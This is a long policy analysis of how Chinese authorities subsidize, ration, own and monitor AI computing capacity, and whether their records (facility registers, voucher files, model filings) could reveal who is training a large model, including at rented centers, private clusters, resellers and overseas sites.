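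Governments could learn more by comparing companies just above and below an eligibility threshold. In Liaoning, for example, a company that spends 260,000 yuan a year on compute qualifies and one that spends 240,000 doesn't. If the two groups looked much the same a year later, the vouchers probably made little difference to companies of that size. Some companies would spend a little more just to qualify, which would bias the result. Shanghai seems to be continuing with vouchers without such a study. In August 2026 its planners again promised to promote them for compute, models and training data, Yicai reported.

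### How much of a list of trainers the files contain

Shanghai's files on the companies that apply are close to a list of who trained what. They contain each company's name, official identity number and main shareholders, the chips it rented and the size of each model it trained. The 128 chips in the example could perform at most 2.7 × 10^23 operations over 90 days. A developer renting 50,000 chips would fill in the same form if it applied, and the city could see a frontier training run in detail.

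Such a developer has good reasons not to apply. If it owns its chips, it has no rent to claim. The ban on ties also excludes a developer that rents from a cloud company in the same group, as Alibaba's model team presumably does. An independent start-up that rents thousands of chips from an unrelated company could apply, but even Shenzhen's 10 million yuan would cover only a few percent of a bill in the hundreds of millions.

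The caps also limit how much a subsidized company has to document. In Jiangxi, a buyer at the full subsidy rate reaches the cap after spending 5 million yuan, and has no financial reason to submit contracts beyond that. The file could include a small rental but not a much larger one by the same company.

The records also come late. Beijing's 2026 guide covers compute delivered between September 8, 2025, and March 31, 2026. Shanghai takes applications four times a year, and Jiangxi normally takes them once a year. Officials would usually learn about a training run after some or all of it had finished, so voucher records are more useful for investigating past runs than for detecting one in progress.

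Finally, the files are spread across the science bureau in Shenzhen, the economy bureaus in Shanghai and Beijing, and the development and reform commission in Jiangxi. A national agency could match companies across cities by their identity numbers, but it would have to go back to the contracts and logs to compare their training runs, because only Shanghai's form covers both the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

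## How far the state decides who gets compute

A voucher lowers the price of compute, but a company still has to find chips to rent or buy. Chinese officials can affect whether it can by approving large data centers, controlling imports of foreign chips, and running computing centers through state companies and laboratories. They could also, in principle, put some customers' jobs ahead of others on the network. The evidence is strongest for imports. In 2026 officials rationed the Nvidia chips that individual companies could bring into mainland China, but under the network's published procedures, suppliers and customers mostly make their own deals.

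### Permission to build

Any new site big enough to train a frontier model needs official approval before construction starts. Under rules the NDRC issued in 2023, a project that will use 5 million kilowatt-hours or more a year has to pass an energy-conservation review (节能审查). At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus, a training run of 10^26 operations, with chips running at a third of their rated speed, would use about 180 million kilowatt-hours, some 35 times the threshold. The review applies to both developers' private clusters and commercial data centers, so officials could block either.

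The reviewers look at electricity, however, and a data center owner who passes can rent to anyone. Likewise, the planning rules on hubs, green power and empty racks influence where companies build much more than who uses the machines.

Local officials also have little reason to turn a developer away. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centers in which towns and counties have won investments from some major cities. It also reports worries about overbuilding. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* contrasts the opposition that American companies face with "smooth sailing" for Chinese ones. If one county refused a project, the company could probably find another county that wanted it, unless the central government had told all of them to refuse.

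### Permission to buy chips

To buy Nvidia's better chips legally, a Chinese company needs permission from both Washington and Beijing, and each has at times blocked what the other allowed. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 the United States began requiring a license to export the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. Washington reopened sales that summer, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China.

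The H200, a much faster chip, went through a similar sequence.

| Date | United States and Nvidia | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump allows H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | Officials are slow to let the chips in |
| January 2026 | Washington starts reviewing export applications one by one | Imports remain blocked |
| May 2026 | Reuters reports US approval for 10 Chinese buyers; Nvidia has earned nothing from H200 sales in China | Imports remain blocked |
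| July 2026 | A US official says deliveries have begun in very small numbers | Officials tell leading AI companies that they can buy limited quantities |
| August 2026 | | ByteDance and Tencent receive chips under case-by-case import licenses |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200-class chips to China | Large-volume imports still lack approval |

The July decision came close to direct allocation. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, but each had to state how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The officials had not set a total, though it might be less than 200,000. They also wanted companies to train models on the H200s and favor Chinese processors for running them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import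 approval* (2026) reports. Both articles rely on the technology publication The Information, which cited two unnamed people.

If the account is right, officials were choosing among named companies and steering the chips toward a particular kind of work. They were also collecting a leading developer's own explanation of why it needs more compute, information that the facility register does not include.

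An H200 has about the same 16-bit speed as an H100, so 200,000 H200s would equal about 9 percent of China's official AI capacity in June 2026. Far fewer have arrived. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong, where those chips were to stay, can't supply enough power to run them. One of AsiaOne's sources said that several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 by early November.

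At a third of their rated speed, 10,000 H200s would take nearly a year to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, while 100,000 would take about five weeks. A developer with only 10,000 could still use its older chips, Chinese chips or machines abroad, but the import limit would affect which models it could train and how soon.

AsiaOne's sources say about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, which would add 27 percent to national capacity. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ended October 25, or about 16 billion yuan by Caixin's conversion. AsiaOne reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, three times its price a year earlier. Even at the earlier price, about 250,000 yuan per chip, the quarter's sales would cover only about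 64,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold others in the previous quarter, or shipped some without yet counting the revenue. Otherwise the stockpile must be much smaller than AsiaOne's sources say.

Chinese officials want to protect domestic chip makers and have cited a cybersecurity risk in American hardware, but they also know that developers are short of compute. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the July decision was meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while self-sufficiency remained the goal. A small quota that officials can raise or lower fits that explanation.

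Intermediaries bring in chips without approval, so state control has gaps. In October, sellers were offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington doesn't allow into China, for more than 20 million yuan each. ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country, several times the H200 deliveries that AsiaOne describes. Permission therefore matters most to big, visible companies that can't easily risk an illegal purchase.

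Going into December 2026, Nvidia had stopped supplying new H200s to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation there. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Caixin linked the decision to new management's greater caution about China. So the halt is not in itself evidence of Chinese control, although Nvidia has less reason to ship chips that its customers can't bring into China.

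### Domestic chips in state-funded data centers

Officials have more direct power over projects that the state helps fund. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

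A newer proposal would extend this preference to the national network. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, relays a Bloomberg report that an NDRC draft would have Chinese suppliers provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips. This would be looser than the reported 2025 rule but might cover many more data centres. Bloomberg's sources described a draft, so the figure could change.

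Both the April 2025 survey and Xiamen's platform count Chinese chips separately, so the state's records would be very useful for checking whether a subsidized center has bought the hardware such rules require. These counts are of little use for identifying a training run.

A domestic-chip rule also gives developers whose software runs on Nvidia chips a reason to avoid state-funded centers, even if the operators would rent to them.

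### State ownership

Under the NDRC draft, the government would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years to link the country's computing facilities into one grid by 2028, and the state companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it. That comes to 400 billion yuan a year, about five times Tencent's capital spending in 2025. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) gives a much higher figure of $532 billion for the investment behind MIIT's 2030 capacity target. The larger figure may include private investment, but Hart's site is a weak source and the two plans may not cover the same things.

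State bodies already own some very large clusters. The core node of the National Supercomputing Internet in Zhengzhou began trial operation on February 5, 2026, with more than 30,000 Chinese-made AI chips, and had 60,000 by mid-April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). District-level centers like Xiamen's Siming are far smaller.

An owner can choose its customers, and public owners often have particular ones in mind. The Zhengzhou cluster is meant for scientific research and industry. People's Daily Online's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) describes a computing center in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, that serves tourism, government offices and companies that process satellite data, one of which built its ground station next door. A start-up training a chatbot could presumably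 rent chips at either place, though neither was built mainly for such customers.

No single official controls all state-owned compute. China Mobile and China Telecom compete for customers, and cities use their computing centers to lure companies away from one another. Many local government centers are short of customers, so they can't easily ration compute. The central government can give orders to its telecom companies much more easily than to a county's computing center. If the NDRC's draft takes effect as reported, companies that Beijing can instruct directly would hold more of the country's compute.

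### How the largest developers get compute

The biggest AI developers get compute mainly by buying chips and installing them in data centers they own or lease. Tencent has described its compute shortage in the most detail. Its capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, only 3 percent more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent 31.9 billion yuan, 16 percent more than a year earlier, China Securities Journal reported.

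Those figures also show when the shortage became worse. Tencent must have spent about 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 and an average of 17 billion in each of the other three. The drop followed the American license requirement for the H20 in April 2025, and Beijing's pressure against Nvidia chips came later that year. Capital spending also covers buildings and other equipment, so chips may not explain the whole drop.

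Tang Daosheng, the Tencent executive, told the newspaper that he hoped to have more Chinese chips in the second half of 2026, mainly for running models. He didn't think designing a chip in-house would help, because the bottleneck was manufacturing, and no chip maker he dealt with could produce enough. He described the whole problem as buying and using hardware. He thought scheduling mattered when compute was scarce, by which he meant getting more out of the chips that Tencent and the country already had. He gave no example of officials assigning capacity to his company.

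ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have looked for substitutes. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that they ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export rules. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders. That would still be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. The orders probably overstate what the companies need, since buyers who expect to get only a small fraction of their order have reason to ask for too much.

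Huawei designs its own AI chips and runs them at its own sites, such as the Horinger campus, so it doesn't depend on import permits in the same way. It also uses some of the 36 data centers in Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, which serve JD.com and other companies.

DeepSeek has reportedly chosen Huawei's hardware too. Hart describes a plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia. Huawei rates the chip at one PFLOPS at 8-bit precision, or about half that at 16-bit, so the site would have roughly 80,000 P at 16-bit. At a third of that speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. DeepSeek was also among the companies Beijing told they could buy H200s. If both reports are right, DeepSeek may want Nvidia chips for training while it builds a larger Chinese system.

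Smaller developers are also building data centers. Hsiao (2026), in *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center*, reports that the AI company Z.ai has completed a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips. At Horinger's ratio of speed to power, a full gigawatt would support about 470,000 P, more than a fifth of the official national total. One mid-sized company probably doesn't operate that much. The gigawatt may be the site's eventual power supply, with far fewer chips installed so far.

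Chinese companies get around Beijing's import limits mainly by using compute abroad. ByteDance and Tencent could in principle use most of their US-licensed H200s outside the mainland, if they find a place with enough electricity. Chinese companies also rent an estimated one million H100-equivalents overseas. In this overseas market, the American company Nvidia has more say than Beijing over who gets compute. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. A provider that mostly serves Chinese developers would have to find other customers or risk losing its chip supply.

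### Priority in scheduling

Under the published plans, MIIT's nodes act as brokers, and their procedure has no step in which officials remove one customer's job to make room for another. Priority could matter a great deal if officials instead decided whom to cut off first, as on a power grid during a shortage.

Some forms of priority are ordinary engineering, such as Zhang Xianghong's ambulance lane for remote surgery. Guangxi's draft standard would record each job's priority, but nearly every large computer system assigns one to order its queue. Neither involves ranking companies by political or industrial importance, although the same software could do that if someone configured it to.

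Officials also have emergency powers that don't depend on the network. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets governments at county level and above requisition privately owned facilities and equipment when state reserves fall short. Owners must comply but can claim compensation. The law is worded broadly enough to cover data centers, and the registers would help officials find one with the right chips. Requisitioning a data center in a war or disaster would be very different from routinely deciding who trains models.

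The H200 permits remain the clearest example of officials rationing compute among named companies. Officials rationed the chips as they crossed the border, before any scheduling platform could have listed them.

### Market or plan

Chinese officials and executives describe the network in terms of both markets and planning. At a news conference on June 18, 2026, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said market forces would play a "decisive role" in developing it, while the commission would strengthen coordination and provide policy guidance. *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026) reported the remarks nine days after news of the NDRC draft that would have two state telecom companies run most of the network.

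The phrase is weaker evidence than it sounds in English. The Communist Party adopted it in 2013 to describe the market's role in allocating resources generally, and it has continued to plan and own a large part of the economy. Still, the NDRC promised "market-based scheduling" (市场化调度), according to China Securities Journal, when it could have promised unified state scheduling.

The same newspaper used the expression "the whole country as one chessboard" (全国一盘棋), which suggests a single player moving the pieces. An unnamed expert at a telecom operator explained it as a way to make better use of isolated facilities and turn compute into a basic public service, like water or electricity. Xia Lixue, the chief executive of the AI infrastructure company Infinigence (无问芯穹), wanted compute to become a "public resource" instead of a "scarce commodity". Infinigence sells software for combining different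 kinds of chips, so it would benefit from such a network. Fang Lei of Jiuzhang Yunji wanted the state to build the infrastructure and leave its use to competition between companies.

Several facts support the view that the network is a tool of central allocation. The state already rations imported chips, favors Chinese hardware and owns much of the infrastructure. It also built the monitoring system first, as a government preparing to allocate compute would. Officials could later use a platform that locates idle chips to tell the chips' owners whom to serve. If the shortage lasted, ministries would face pressure to reserve capacity for projects they considered important.

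The industrial-policy reading explains more of what the network does now. The platforms help half-empty centers find customers, while owners keep control of their machines. The interconnection plan leaves out capacity that a company keeps for itself, whereas a government that wanted to allocate compute to frontier developers would start with the large clusters those developers own or lease.

The two readings lead to different predictions when two customers want the same cluster from a state telecom company. Under a market system, the company would rent to whoever paid more or signed first, while under central allocation an official could tell it to take the lower offer because that customer's model mattered more to the government. The network's builders may not yet know which rule would apply, because it is still unsettled whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority.

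## Could the authorities tell who is training a large model?

The published national forms don't collect information about individual training runs, so an official looking for a large one in these records would have to start with its size. A customer renting 1,000 PFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) could perform at most 7.8 × 10^24 operations. At 40 percent of rated speed, which the industry ministry's research academy considers good, the total would be 3.1 × 10^24.

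Suppose the official cares about training runs above 10^25 operations, the threshold above which European law puts extra duties on a model's developer. By the academy's chip count, training GPT-4 took about 2.7 × 10^25 operations if its chips also ran at 40 percent of peak speed. At that efficiency, a 90-day run would need about 3,200 PFLOPS of capacity to reach 10^25 operations, or roughly 0.15 percent of China's AI capacity in June 2026.

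The run would be easier to find than that percentage suggests, because its chips normally have to be in one place. It would need about 10,300 A100s or 3,250 H100s. China has 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). If every chip in the country were as fast as an A100, those 52 would be almost the only candidates. With faster chips, smaller sites could also host the run, but fewer than 700 sites can have the required 3,200 PFLOPS each without exceeding the national total. An official with the facility register could list the candidates in an afternoon, but it would be harder to find out which of their users are training a model.

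Xiamen's platform would show who those users were and how busy their chips were each hour, but the city's entire public computing capacity would take about 109 days to perform 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilization.

### What steady use can show

Training keeps chips busy day and night, while the load from inference rises and falls with user demand. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems AI causes, describes training chips running at or near their rated power for several days to several months. If a customer's 10,000 chips stay that busy for two months, training is a reasonable guess.

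It is still only a guess that a steady load means training. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) includes a simulated inference workload whose average load is 92 percent of its peak. The profile came from a modeling tool, not a real data center, but a busy service with customers in many time zones could plausibly have a similar load, which would be hard to tell from training in hourly readings. Inference is also becoming the more likely explanation for a busy chip. The market researcher IDC predicted in June 2026 that inference would make up more than 70 percent of demand for AI compute by 2027.

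Much finer readings can separate the two. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models their classifier had not seen. The step in which the chip updates the model was particularly easy to recognize. Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, so a cheaper instrument might be enough, but it would still have to take tens of thousands of readings a second. Xiamen collects one reading an hour, and Guangxi's draft standard calls for one a minute.

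A site's electricity meter measures the combined power use of many jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this as one dominant training run plus smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, with power use in the smaller training runs fluctuating in the same frequency range as in the large one. Operators can also let training jobs fill whatever capacity inference leaves free. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand* (2026) simulates this arrangement and finds that mixing the jobs evens out total demand. A data center can therefore draw steady power without hosting any large run.

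Customer accounts also may not match the groups training models. A university might rent 3,200 PFLOPS for 40 research groups, each doing no more than a fortieth of the computing that looks suspicious, but Xiamen's platform would show a single customer with steadily busy chips. A developer could also rent 800 PFLOPS through each of four subsidiaries, and none of them would stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that one actor could be coordinating all of a cloud provider's customers, and notes that a job can be split into parts that run one after another as well as at the same time.

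Splitting a training run in sequence is much easier, because the chips at the two centers never have to work together. A developer could train for a month at one center, save the half-finished model and continue at another. With the extra data that training needs, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit line can send in under 15 minutes. To detect this, officials would have to notice that one customer's use stopped just as another's began, possibly in a different province.

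Even after identifying the right customer, the official could overestimate how much computation the training run used. A chip can be busy 95 percent of the time and still reach only 40 percent of its rated speed, because it spends much of that time moving data or waiting for it. Multiplying rated speed by the hourly utilization reading would make the run look more than twice as large as it was.

### A start-up in a connected public center

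A start-up that rents 3,200 PFLOPS for 90 days at a connected public center would leave the most complete records. MIIT has the center in its register, and the National Data Administration's platform receives some data from the center's machines. If the rental went through an interconnection node, the regional node has the start-up's request and passes business information to the national node. In a city with Xiamen's reporting system, the center also reports the start-up's name, identity number, contract and hourly chip use.

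The start-up would use about 22 million A100-hours, which would cost 67 million to 400 million yuan at the prices quoted for vouchers. If it applied for a voucher in Shanghai, it would also have to describe the model. If it listed 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the city could calculate that the run would take about 10^25 operations, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission also subsidizes training data bought from unrelated suppliers, so the city might see the start-up buying data before the run begins.

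City officials with all these records could identify the start-up with fair confidence. National officials might see only that a large block of chips was busy, because no public document shows that they receive customers' names. But they could call the center, which would know who was renting 10,000 of its chips.

### A company with its own cluster

When a developer trains on its own chips, no supplier reports it as a customer and no node handles an order. But the facility is hard to hide. At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus, the run would draw almost 7 megawatts, 27 times the threshold for the register and more than three times the level at which Shanghai checks energy use. The site's owner should have reported its chips in the 2025 survey. If energy inspectors came, they would also have monthly electricity figures and perhaps a form that mentions "AI training".

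Officials can identify the developer more easily at a private cluster than at a rented center, because a private cluster usually has one user and its owner is probably the developer or a subsidiary. The records can also show that a company has enough chips to train a frontier model. But large developers also use their chips to answer millions of users' questions, and an annual energy report doesn't separate that work from training. So officials could know that a company owned 30,000 chips without knowing that it had used 10,000 of them for one model since March.

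Hourly data from a private cluster would show when a large block of chips became steadily busy, but it is still unclear whether MIIT's automated monitoring covers AI developers.

### A tenant behind a reseller

Suppose a cloud company rents 10,000 PFLOPS from a computing center and sublets it to 30 customers, one of which takes 3,200 PFLOPS for a training run. The center would report the cloud company as the user. An official checking for steady, high use might flag the right machines but attribute the training run to the cloud company instead of its customer.

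If the cloud company sold the job through an interconnection node, the monitoring data that the construction plan for those nodes requires from resellers should lead officials to the tenant. If the company found the tenant itself and used its own software, only its own records would contain the tenant's name. Officials could request those records if they knew which company to ask. If the job passed through two or three resellers, they would have to ask each one in turn, and the last might be abroad.

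A tenant in Shanghai that applied for a voucher would reveal itself, because applicants have to document their own computing jobs. A tenant that wanted to avoid being identified would presumably give up the refund.

### Training abroad

Overseas training is the largest known gap, because China's facility records cover only sites inside the country. *Caijing*'s (财经) *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) reports that many Chinese AI companies "train abroad and run at home" (外训内推). They use data centers in Southeast Asia for training, which needs the most powerful chips, and domestic ones to serve users, which is less demanding. Practitioners interviewed for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* said frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class Nvidia chips that Chinese companies reach through partners abroad. If they are right, frontier training runs are the least likely to appear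 in the network's data.

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made one of the most specific public claims about where a Chinese developer trained its models. He alleged that Moonshot AI, which had recently released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, had used a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand for training. *Caijing* reported in August that the US Commerce Department had begun checking Chinese companies' use of chips through third parties abroad. Washington may therefore know more than Beijing about some Chinese training runs, although according to *Caijing*'s account, Kratsios published no evidence with his claim.

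Beijing could still learn of an overseas run in other ways. The developer has to pay a foreign supplier, and Chinese banks process the payment. If the training data included personal or other sensitive information, sending it abroad might require a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The developer usually brings the finished model back to China for release. Of these traces, only the payment might indicate the size of the run.

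American policy may now push some of this training back into China. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity abroad in November because they feared new limits on remote access. In January, the US House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate such access. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reports that by December 2, the three companies were moving money budgeted for Nvidia hardware to domestic chips as restrictions tightened. If they train on those chips in China, Chinese officials will have a better view of their work.

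### Smuggled chips

An operator with smuggled chips has a reason to stay out of the records, but a large cluster of modern chips uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a rated speed of about 2.25 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. The run would take around 1,400 of them, or fewer than 180 eight-chip servers. These would use about 2.5 megawatts, ten times the register's threshold. At October's unofficial price of more than 20 million yuan per server, they would cost over 3.5 billion yuan.

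The 2025 survey asked for the total number of chips and the share made in China. Smuggled chips would be counted in the foreign share and look the same as chips bought legally. Xiamen's platform would require the operator to name the model of each card, and naming one that Washington has never allowed into China would come close to admitting that it was smuggled. The operator could enter an older model instead, although a careful official might question why so few chips were using so much power. Customs might have no record of the shipment, or a false one.

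Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a data center in Shanghai, which has some of the most developed reporting rules in the country. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers also detected signs of Blackwell hardware in Chinese AI models. Neither finding shows whether Chinese officials already knew about the chips.

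Some buyers make little effort to hide their purchases. In October 2026, a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on a US blacklist, and the purchase appeared in procurement records that AsiaOne describes. A buyer like this mainly risks American enforcement, and its own government may be content with the purchase. The totals discussed earlier also suggest that most owners of smuggled chips report them somewhere. Officials probably know about much of this hardware but may be less sure who is using it.

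### What developers tell the internet regulator

The CAC receives information from developers through a system separate from the computing network. Companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people have to assess the services' safety and file their algorithms. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for ChinaTalk based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that this had become two procedures. The algorithm filing (算法备案) was mostly a formality. The large-model filing (大模型备案) was much harder, because officials tested the model themselves and sometimes sent it back for several rounds of changes.

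According to Guangzhou's filing guide, a company first gets a form from the provincial internet regulator, evaluates its own model and submits the results with test accounts. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model, then send the application to the CAC for a second review. A model that passes gets a public filing number. A company that only builds a service on a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration (登记).

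The CAC therefore sees a model when it is nearly ready for release, which may be months after its main training run ended. According to Lawfare, the files include safety reports of more than 100 pages that explain where the training data came from. The Guangzhou guide also lists the algorithm's workings, the rules for labeling data, blocked keywords and test questions. It doesn't mention chips, suppliers or training dates, but it doesn't reproduce the form that companies fill in.

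Peking University's register of large-model projects (校内大模型项目登记表) shows what a fuller form might contain. The university asks how many chips a project uses for training, who made them, whether the team rents from an outside cloud company and where the machines are. Projects that train abroad must name the country. The register also distinguishes pre-training from fine-tuning and covers projects still in development. It is internal to one university, but the university may have modeled it on what regulators ask, since it also records whether a project's base model has a filing number.

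| Information | Guangzhou's filing guide | Peking University's register | Shanghai's voucher forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Sources and amount | Number of tokens |
| Number of chips | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier of compute | Not listed | Yes, if outside the university | Yes |
| Place of training | Not listed | Province or foreign country | Not a separate field |
| Start and end of training | Not listed | No, only the release date | Yes, for each job |
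| Unreleased models | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer applies |

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad. According to Bit Wise, the Chinese technology site 36kr counted 305 models in the country in May 2024, of which only about 45 percent had completed filing. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them.

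The filings also include many projects that involve little training. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports that 72 services completed filing and 49 applications completed the simpler registration in March and April 2026. The registered applications run on other companies' models, and some of the filed services are probably adaptations of open models. The public lists don't distinguish a small fine-tuned model from one that took 10^25 operations to train.

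There is no public evidence that the CAC matches its filings with compute records. Beijing's voucher office links the two in individual cases when it asks an applicant for proof of filing, but this covers only companies that want the subsidy. Matching the records more widely would be technically simple, because both identify organizations. But the organization that files a model may not be the one that rents or owns the chips, so someone would have to work out which subsidiaries belong together.

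Companies may soon have to give officials similar information when they take models abroad, though this too would happen after a model exists. The export controls China proposed in October 2026 cover leading foundation models and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already cleared the process for overseas use by October 25.

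### Divided agencies and reluctant companies

No single agency holds all these records. The CAC has the model filings, MIIT has the facility register and the nodes, and the National Data Administration has the monitoring platform. The commerce ministry handles export controls, and the department that keeps voucher files varies by city. Agencies sometimes cooperate. Three of them worked together on the 2025 survey, and the CAC issued the rules for algorithm filings jointly with MIIT, the police and the market regulator, though combining databases is much harder than issuing joint rules.

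The agencies publish different totals. MIIT put AI capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, while Hu Jianbo, who heads the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2,400 for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Hu's figure was 50.9 percent higher than at the end of 2025, which implies an earlier total of 1,590 EFLOPS. Officials had announced that same total for the end of 2025, so the agencies seem to keep two separate series. The June difference of 215 EFLOPS is enough for about 67 training runs of the size the official is looking for.

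The share of computing capacity connected to the monitoring platform may also be falling as the country adds chips. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, a repost on the minor website 0dev, puts connected capacity at 1.45 million PFLOPS in July 2026, or 59 percent of the total, compared with 72 percent in March. The site is a weak source, though its figure is close to the "more than 60 percent" that People's Daily reported in September. If the figure is right, about a million PFLOPS were outside the platform, enough for some 300 such runs.

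Companies don't always hand over data when the government wants it. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* recalls that Alibaba and Tencent refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. It also cites the researchers Martin Chorzempa and Samm Sacks, who consider poor data sharing one of the most overlooked obstacles to China's social credit system. Companies might give up a chip count more easily, because loan data was central to Alibaba's and Tencent's lending businesses. But a cluster's size and schedule are also trade secrets, and a company that suspects officials of leaking to a state-backed competitor has reason to report as little as possible.

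Companies can also report false figures. Checks against electricity bills or a reseller's records would expose a large unreported cluster more readily than a false description of how a reported one was used.

### What researchers conclude

Researchers on Chinese AI governance have written much more about model filings than about compute records, and they disagree over how much power the filings give the state. Angela Huyue Zhang noted that many companies only had to register their safety assessments and didn't need a license. Matt Sheehan argued that officials in practice treated registration as a license by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews with lawyers fit Sheehan's view better, at least for chatbots and other public services, although the lawyers said the procedure kept changing. A company waiting for approval would find it hard to refuse to answer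 a question about its chips, even if the question wasn't on the form.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) takes the algorithm registry as a sign that the government thinks it can track and evaluate huge numbers of algorithms. It suggests China may be best prepared for a future in which many companies can build advanced models without one enormous training run. That judgment concerns regulators' ability to handle many models, and the registry was never a tool for measuring training. Compliance Week places China's control at the "release gate", when a company wants to launch. *China's AI Landscape* uses the filings to map who is building public-facing models, where and when, and its subtitle calls the result "a free-for-all, not a central plan".

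A model that is never released to the public needs no public filing, so the filing requirement does little to reveal it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes a fictional scenario in which a very powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and outsiders hear only rumors. The government would presumably still know about that model, because its ministries are using it.

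Better detection of training might not help for long either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for oversight as developers gain more from fine-tuning and from using extra computing power when a model answers. Officials who can spot months of steady pre-training could then miss much of what makes a model powerful.

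### Ability, authority and use

The authorities have the technical ability to tell in some cases but not others. Local officials with customer data could probably identify a large run at a public center, and national officials should know who owns most of the big private clusters. They have much weaker records of what those clusters are doing, and no records of the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

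Legal authority is less of an obstacle. The Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when police or state-security agencies need data for an investigation, and the 2023 measures require providers of public AI services to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. An official who already suspects a company can therefore demand far more information than any platform routinely collects.

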